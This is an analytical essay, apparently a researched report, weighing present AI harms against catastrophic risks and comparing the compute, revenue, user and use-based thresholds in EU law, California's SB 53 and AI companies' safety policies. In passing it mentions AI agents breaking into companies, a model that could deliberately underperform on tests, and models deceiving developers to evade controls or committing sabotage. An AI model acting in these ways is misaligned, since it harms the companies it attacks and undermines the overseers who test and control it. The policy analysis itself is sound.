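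Certainty should count for something, since money spent on a danger that doesn't exist is wasted. But expected harm depends on severity as well as probability, and people often spend money on unlikely disasters, as when a homeowner with a dripping tap buys fire insurance. Present harms also involve a lot of uncertainty, such as whether chatbots caused particular suicides. And AI agents have already broken into real companies, which looks like a small version of something much worse. This makes it hard to separate "speculative" risks from real ones. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues against treating "speculative" risks as a separate category and then giving that category low priority.

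The victims of present harms already exist and can describe what happened to them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises longtermism, the view that our decisions should depend mainly on their far-future effects. A longtermist might prefer a slightly lower chance of extinction to a new hospital. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar criticism on behalf of poorer countries, accusing wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

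The objection that future victims are hypothetical is reasonable against an argument that counts trillions of people who may never be born, but much weaker against a warning about the next five years. More than nine in ten of the people who will be alive in 2031 have already been born, so nearly all the victims of a catastrophe that year would be people who exist today, even though we don't know which of them it would kill.

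Existing victims have a claim to compensation that future victims lack. A woman whom Robodebt billed for money she didn't owe is entitled to get it back, and the government can't refuse on the grounds that it has a better use for the money. But her claim doesn't settle how to divide next year's prevention budget between harms that already occur and harms that may come later, because nobody yet knows who the victims of either kind will be.

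Another reason to put present harms first is that someone can be held responsible for them. Investigators can usually find an organisation that designed, sold or used the system, and a court can make it pay. That would be impossible after an extinction. But governments assign responsibility for other dangers in advance. A nuclear power company has to meet safety rules before it starts a reactor, and inspectors can shut the reactor down before an accident happens. If nobody could be sued after a catastrophe, that is a reason to make rules beforehand, and doesn't show that the danger matters less.

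A stronger reason to prioritize present harms is that it is easier to check whether their remedies work. Researchers could run the corrected hospital program on patients' records and see whether it was fairer than the old one. Someone who pays for work against a future catastrophe may never learn whether it helped. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe this as a particular problem for donors who worry about extreme AI risks, because harms that appear only in the future give little feedback on which strategies work.

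Donors can still check intermediate steps, such as whether a repaired network withstands a simulated attack, but these checks don't show how likely a real attack is. Without better feedback, some of the money spent on preventing catastrophes will probably go to things that don't work, and donors should allow for that.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

The remaining reason is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Researchers have tested part of this causal claim.

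Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

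The headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause such disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, belief that AI could cause them rose by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The larger third experiment instead estimated a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. Throughout, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate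 harms than existential ones.

These experiments are good evidence about public concern, but many critics were worried about money, research and lawmakers' time. A survey participant can give both kinds of risk a higher score, because raising one doesn't require lowering the other. But if a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year spends three of them on extinction, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members care about discrimination as much as before. Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing the heads of the largest AI companies talk about extinction for years.

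### Where attention and money went

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of warning language in news coverage of AI rose up to threefold after ChatGPT's release. But most of the harms that journalists described were not existential. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Risks to society ranked first of six categories, and existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists emphasise tangible harms to society more than academic papers on AI risk do.

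A ranking can't show what journalists would have written if nobody had warned of extinction. One AI governance specialist, who admitted to being closer to the safety side, tried to estimate how attention to existential risk affects attention to other AI issues, using Google searches from 2022 and 2023. When searches about existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose slightly and searches about copyright fell slightly. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimate assumed that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, which the specialist acknowledged was unrealistic.

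Some funders gave more to critics of present systems after the warnings of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

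Both sides had received large gifts before. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations seek to advance A.I. for good and also protect the world* lists $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and $26 million for an AI ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard between 2017 and 2022. The later grants are evidence that funding for work on present harms did not collapse. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because interest in AI was growing quickly and funding might otherwise have risen more.

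Governments' attention shifted between present harms and existential risk, but the debate about catastrophe did not drive present harms off the agenda. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Days later, at the UK's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The House of Lords later called fears of apocalypse exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. By the Paris summit of 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Campos and Schiff also note that AI ethics has been unusually successful, for a new technology, at winning policymakers' attention.

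Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. This suggests that few established researchers move between the two. But the fields could still compete for new students and grants, which co-authorship data would not show.

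In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor described another kind of distraction. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reported on 10 September, drew far more coverage than the summer's break-ins by AI agents, even though the break-ins had happened and Coxon was making a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor put the difference at orders of magnitude but gave no count of articles. They explained that hacks are in the news every day and that these had done no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the thought of everyone dying is visceral. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reported that Clement Delangue, head of the hacked company Hugging Face, dismissed Coxon's expertise, comparing asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change.

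In this case, the neglected story was also about a possible catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments spend far too little preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks, and they think the danger of AI agents taking over much of the internet at least deserves study. If they are right, dramatic predictions can distract people from catastrophic risks that have stronger evidence, as well as from present harms. But the publicity may also have helped. Many more people were paying attention when, two days after The National's report, Amodei published an essay that used the Hugging Face break-in as one of its main arguments.

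### Severity, irreversibility and time

People who reject priority for present harms usually start with the severity of possible disasters. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to Nature's editors, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Neglecting a catastrophe is therefore justified only if it is improbable enough, given how many people it could kill.

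Some catastrophes would also be irreversible. Many present harms, such as a teenager's suicide, are irreversible for the victims, but courts, journalists and engineers can investigate them and help prevent more. A large enough catastrophe would destroy the institutions that do this work.

The other argument is that responses take time, so people have to start work before there is much evidence of the danger. A government that ranked problems by last year's damage would start too late. AI Futures Project similarly objects to waiting until risks are immediate. The delay is a good reason to start early on future risks, but not necessarily to spend the most money on them. A government could train inspectors and develop tests now while spending most of its budget on present harms.

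### What 272 experts expected

The strength of these arguments depends on how likely a catastrophe is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries on that question. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

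The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

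If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They also considered a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
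| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The figures for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with safeguards. Critics of the extinction statement had asked for more attention to such problems, along with the concentration of power. The experts thought these problems could also become catastrophic, so the study gives little support to the idea that present concerns are small and future ones large.

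These percentages are not estimates of extinction. The $100 billion threshold is especially low compared with the threshold of a million deaths, since treating the two as equal values each life at $100,000, which few people would accept. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, the estimated probability of one by 2030 was only 0.01% to 0.35%.

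The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They had no record of accurate forecasting, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Some had volunteered for the study, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Each also rated the severity of risks in their own field, which they might consider unusually important. Three rounds of discussion can't remove a bias that the whole group shares, though they can clear up misunderstandings.

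Nor did the experts estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that chance would be

**1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%**

If the same event triggered all 18, the chance would be only 10%. Real risks probably overlap, since an AI-designed weapon could count under both top categories.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's official page, notes that most systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers, although they thought users and the public were the most vulnerable. So people can assign responsibility for a catastrophe before it happens. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what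 they would cost, and deciding where to spend money requires that information as well as a list of the worst risks.

### Comparing programmes instead of harms

An invented example shows why. Harm A injures 1,000 people a year. Harm B has a 1% chance per decade of killing a million people, which makes 10,000 expected deaths a decade, or 1,000 a year. A government can afford one of these programmes, which all cost the same:

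| Programme | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Reduce harm A by 10% | 100 injuries prevented |
| Reduce harm B by 1% | 10 deaths prevented |
| Reduce harm B by 20% | 200 deaths prevented |

Harm B is clearly worse than harm A, since it causes as many expected deaths as A causes injuries. But if the only programme available for B reduces it by 1%, the choice between that programme and the one for A depends on how bad a death is compared with an injury. If a death is ten times as bad, the two programmes are equally good. If the injuries are cuts and bruises, a death is far more than ten times as bad and the money should go to B. If they are severe brain injuries, the programme for A may be the better choice. A programme that reduces B by 20% would be better than either on any reasonable view.

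The result also depends on the 1% figure. If the true chance of B is 0.01% per decade, the 20% reduction prevents only two expected deaths a year and beats the programme for A only if a death is more than 50 times as bad as an injury. Experience would be little help in choosing between these estimates. Even at 1% per decade, the chance of a century without the catastrophe is 90%. The 20% reduction raises that to 92%, so a century without the catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the programme for B had worked.

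Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a July 2024 essay, listed in their *At a glance*, that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. This is a serious objection to anyone who treats a guess of 1% as a measurement. But a government that refuses to guess still has to set a budget. If it spends nothing on harm B, it is acting as if the risk were tiny or the programme useless, and it may have no better evidence for that than for the 1%. It could instead look for programmes that would be worth their cost under a wide range of estimates.

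The government can also divide its money between the two harms. Suppose the first $10 million spent on A prevents 100 injuries, but the next $10 million prevents only 20 because the easiest cases come first. Suppose also that $10 million buys the 1% reduction in B and that a death is ten times as bad as an injury. Spending $20 million on A prevents 120 injuries, while spending $10 million on each harm prevents the equivalent of 200. So people who disagree about which harm is worse could still agree to fund some work on each.

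### Two attempts to end the dispute

Sætra and Danaher would resolve the dispute with the ordinary methods of risk management. They place each risk on a matrix by likelihood and impact, and tentatively rate extinction from runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in impact. They then apply two principles. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should match its size, and alignment means that managers should consider all the risks jointly so that the responses to them fit together.

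One analogy for dealing with both present harms and future risks is a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business model may fail. Competent executives would plan for both. They would not try to reduce every risk, because they could also tolerate one, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Similarly, a government could accept that extinction is possible and still decide to tolerate the risk for now.

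A matrix makes people state their assumptions, but it can't measure the probabilities. A box marked "low likelihood" might contain both a 1% risk and a 0.001% risk, which call for very different budgets. Some critics reject the method itself. They see the choice of which risks to measure as political, and they distrust the motives of those who warn of extinction. Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, has said that such people are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher accept that a matrix is unlikely to persuade these critics.

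Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether the two kinds of risk are separate. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, smaller harms gradually weaken a society's ability to withstand shocks until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Like Boudreaux on the RAND panel, she compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do permanent damage.

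Her example is an imagined world in 2040. Fake documents and videos are so common that people can barely hold a rational public debate. Criminals have assembled household devices into networks that attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with, because people who have lost their jobs and trust nobody are unlikely to cooperate in an emergency.

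Accumulated harms could make a society more likely to collapse even if shocks become no more frequent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 on some scale. Shocks above 100 happen once in 1,000 years on average, and shocks above 50 once in 100 years. If accumulated harms reduce the largest shock the society can survive from 100 to 50, its yearly chance of collapse rises from 0.1% to 1%, and its chance of collapse over 50 years rises from about 5% to about 40%.

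If Kasirzadeh is right, work on some present harms also reduces existential risk. But her 2040 world is a thought experiment, and she leaves open how to find the point at which a society becomes too weak. Societies also recover from damage, and her diagram allows for temporary recoveries. Her argument applies best to harms that weaken institutions many people depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots that answer questions directly, which leaves news sites with fewer readers and speeds up the decline of journalism. A wrongful arrest is terrible for the victim but probably does little to bring society closer to collapse. It still deserves a remedy, so reducing existential risk should not be the only reason to care about present harms.

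### Shared measures and real conflicts

Some measures help with both present and future harms. Repairing software flaws protects a hospital from today's criminals and could later protect a power grid from a more capable AI agent. Independent audits could reveal racial bias in a medical program or dangerous abilities in a frontier model, as long as auditors can see the company's data. Sætra and Danaher relay a suggestion that the two sides could campaign together for algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI, even if they distrust each other. Teaching officials to check automated decisions before acting on them would have helped Robodebt's victims and might also prevent a more advanced system from doing damage.

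Measures that address both present and future harms still need different specialists for each. A statistician who can find bias in a hospital's records may not know how to test whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. An agency that can hire only one of these specialists has to decide which problem matters more, even if its law covers both well.

Some measures reduce one harm but increase another. To catch someone planning a biological attack, a company may have to scan millions of private conversations, which reduces users' privacy. Releasing a model's weights lets independent researchers examine it for bias and makes users less dependent on a few large companies, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Slowing frontier model development could give people more time to prevent a catastrophe, but it would delay any improvements that make existing products safer.

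The conflict over power may be the hardest to resolve. A rule that let only a few closely supervised companies build the most capable models would give inspectors fewer places to watch and might make it harder for reckless developers to compete. But it would also give those companies even more control over a technology that a billion people use. Experts in the Delphi study gave concentration of power an 18% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, so the rule could reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another.

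## What laws and company policies measure

A rule for the most capable or most widely used models needs a threshold, a measured value at which the rule starts to apply. The EU's AI Act bases a threshold on the number of calculations used to train a model, the EU's Digital Services Act on the number of users, and California on both training calculations and company revenue. A system can far exceed one of these thresholds without coming close to the others. Other parts of the AI Act apply based only on a system's purpose.

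### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this group if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers). Lawmakers did not change this figure when they amended the Act in July 2026.

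Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than nine months to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

The computing power used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do, but it has practical advantages. Models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, but they can test a model only afterwards. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly, but it can't change how much computing power was used to train it.

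California's SB 53 includes similar considerations. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check it.

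The main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Suppose training becomes g times as efficient each year. If a capability first took C operations, the number of years until a developer can reproduce it with only T operations is

**t = log(C/T) / log g**

With a threefold gain each year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take only 10^25 after about 2.1 years. From then on, a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching the EU's trigger. A fixed threshold can also become too low, because models that are no longer near the frontier will pass 10^25 as companies buy more and better chips.

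The European Commission can therefore change the number without a new law. It could also add thresholds, according to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. This is much faster than writing a new law, but someone still has to notice that the number is out of date.

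The number of training operations also doesn't reflect capability gained after training. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from a different test setup, not extra training. Developers can make a model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, without bringing it any closer to a threshold based on training operations.

### What revenue adds

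SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for later refinements, such as reinforcement learning. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it on release. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

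The law places further duties on companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The revenue test concentrates these duties on the largest AI companies, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. These companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. The legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that new laws might then be needed.

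Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and have no customers. It would have only the lighter duties, even though its model might be as dangerous as a rival's. Revenue is also a poor guide to scale of use, because a company that gives its model away may have millions of users and earn almost nothing from them.

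### Counting users

The AI Act's second route, a decision by the Commission, takes scale of use into account. The criteria the Commission must consider, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of business and end users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use, according to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Commission can therefore classify a widely used model as a systemic risk even if its developer used fewer than 10^25 operations to train it. But the Commission must decide on each model, so having many users does not automatically bring the duties into force.

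The Digital Services Act has a simpler test, based on number of users. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first chatbot to be designated. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and public security, among others.

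These duties are a much better fit than a test of weapons knowledge for the harms that families and state attorneys general allege in lawsuits against OpenAI. But the Commission designated ChatGPT because it searches the web. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of the search function, and a conversation with ChatGPT doesn't necessarily involve a search.

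It is therefore unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They also see an argument for covering chat, because OpenAI has to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from search. If that argument fails, the new duties could cover a request for restaurant reviews but not a teenager's long private conversation with ChatGPT.

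A fixed user threshold also places very different services in the same tier. Roblox, a gaming platform designated on the same day, had about 46.6 million monthly users, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. It has the same tier of duties as a service more than three times its size, while a service with 44 million users has none of them.

### Rules that depend on use

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk based on their use, regardless of computing power or number of users. These uses include decisions about public benefits, credit scores and emergency calls. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 58* explains that benefits decisions are included because people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position.

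The European Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). In the guidelines' examples, whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on its role in a decision. In the Commission's *Essential Services*, a program that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a human official then investigates, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A program that only translates the application, or summarises a medical report that the official must still check, is exempt.

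This approach can cover simple systems that do serious harm, but its duties have not started. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but in July lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI in certain regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028.

Many older systems will have even longer to comply. Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if someone significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public agency that introduces a program in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

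The same amendments introduced a ban on "nudification" systems much faster. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or supply a system in the EU if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image tools if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the company has no reasonable safeguards. Advertising a product as an ordinary photo editor doesn't by itself exempt it.

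Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). It made those requests under the Digital Services Act, so it is using its powers over very large services to help enforce a ban that applies even to an app with a single user.

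### Thresholds that companies set themselves

AI companies' policies mostly measure capability directly. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. To meet the threshold for novel weapons, a model has to provide the expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise get by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic adopted this narrower definition in May 2026, before the August risk report that used it.

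Another of Anthropic's thresholds combines capability with use. It concerns misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings", where people rely heavily on systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. A model might cross this threshold without becoming more capable if its developer gives it more important work.

The consequences of crossing a threshold vary. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain filters, access controls and security measures whatever its competitors do. For sabotage, it promises to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

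In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the February 2026 version of the policy had no mechanism to stop a release and let Anthropic judge its own safety arguments. He also noted that it had dropped its category for hacking, which remained a core test at OpenAI and Google. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A company can evidently act without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no written promise to hold it to.

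OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation.

### Speed as a trigger

Anthropic also has a threshold for speed of improvement. One way to reach it is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and training efficiency each triple. Together they make a ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

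There are two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for progress to become twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the change, and further acceleration must look likely. The second way is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

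Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the doubling refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Staff reports that a new model made them 12 times as productive therefore did not show that the company had crossed the threshold. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is closer to what the policy measures, but its margin of error includes values above and below two, so it can't show whether the company had crossed the threshold either.

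OpenAI's 2025 framework also uses speed. Its highest self-improvement threshold includes completing a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework includes a level at which AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates.

None of the laws described here uses speed of improvement as a trigger. As technology advances, the Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds and California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but faster progress does not by itself trigger duties under either law. Speed would also fit poorly with California's criteria for a workable trigger, because a company can't know before training a model how fast it will improve, people disagree about which scale to use, and outsiders would need the company's confidential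 data to check the result.

A company's threshold for speed of improvement could still gain some legal force in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans it makes them publish. But Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers its SB 53 duties in separate documents.

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help with AI research. This would limit the speed of improvement, but the wait would start whenever a company finished a model that advanced the frontier, even if progress had been slow. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, which the law does not require.

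### Anthropic's proposals to Congress

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require capability tests for every model above a certain amount of computing power. Amodei compared it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. These evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block models with unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

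This would partly address the weakness of computing power as a measure, because a harmless model above the trigger would be tested first and could avoid restrictions by passing. A dangerous model below the trigger would still not be tested.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

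Requiring a court's approval would make it harder for a government to punish a company for political reasons, which Amodei had worried about in June. But the dangers he describes would be difficult to prove "imminent". If a model has a 2% chance of helping someone cause a disaster over the next three years, officials might reasonably want to block it, but they could hardly prove that a disaster was about to happen. If evaluators don't need a license, a developer could also look for a lenient one. So even a law with a well-chosen trigger can do little if the government must then meet too high a standard of proof.

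### Three systems under these rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a frontier model with 5 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own staff use it. The model is far above the EU's computing-power threshold, but the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The Digital Services Act doesn't apply either, because the model has no public users.

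SB 53 requires the company to include internal use in its safety plan and send California regular summaries of the risk. The company may not have to report every serious accident, because the "critical safety incidents" it must report mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A repeat of Claude's break-ins would probably not qualify, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

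Suppose 50 million people in the EU use a companion chatbot every month. Its developer used 10^23 operations to train the underlying model, a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's. The Commission could still decide that the model's impact makes it a systemic risk. The chatbot exceeds the Digital Services Act's user threshold, but that threshold applies only to search engines and online platforms. The chatbot might qualify as one of these if it searches the web or lets users publish characters for one another, but it might not if it only offers private chats.

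The AI Act's high-risk list includes chatbots that decide how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help, but ordinary companion chatbots are not designed for that. Since August 2026, their providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That would not protect someone who knows the companion is a machine and depends on it anyway. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. To use that ban, an authority would have to show that the chatbot distorts users' behaviour and is likely to harm them, and causation is the main dispute in the existing lawsuits.

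Finally, suppose a European welfare agency uses a small statistical model to score claims for possible fraud. Training the model took almost no computing power. The number of users is misleading because the agency is the only user, but the claimants are the people at risk. Only one government used Robodebt, which affected more than 440,000 people.

The AI Act's high-risk list covers the fraud score whatever its size, although the duties won't apply before December 2027. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so even then it might not cover one that simply averaged people's income, as Robodebt did, although an agency could do the same harm with a spreadsheet.

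| System | What catches it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model used only inside its developer | SB 53, through computing power, with further duties because of revenue; the developer's own thresholds, if it has them | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, until the model goes on the market; the Digital Services Act |
| Companion chatbot with 50 million EU users | The duty to disclose that it is AI; possibly the Digital Services Act, a Commission decision on systemic risk, or the ban on exploiting vulnerable people | Both computing-power triggers; the high-risk list; company thresholds for catastrophic risk |
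| Benefits-fraud score used by one agency | The AI Act's high-risk list, from December 2027, or by August 2030 if the system is already in use and its design stays the same | Both computing-power triggers; the Digital Services Act; company thresholds for catastrophic risk |
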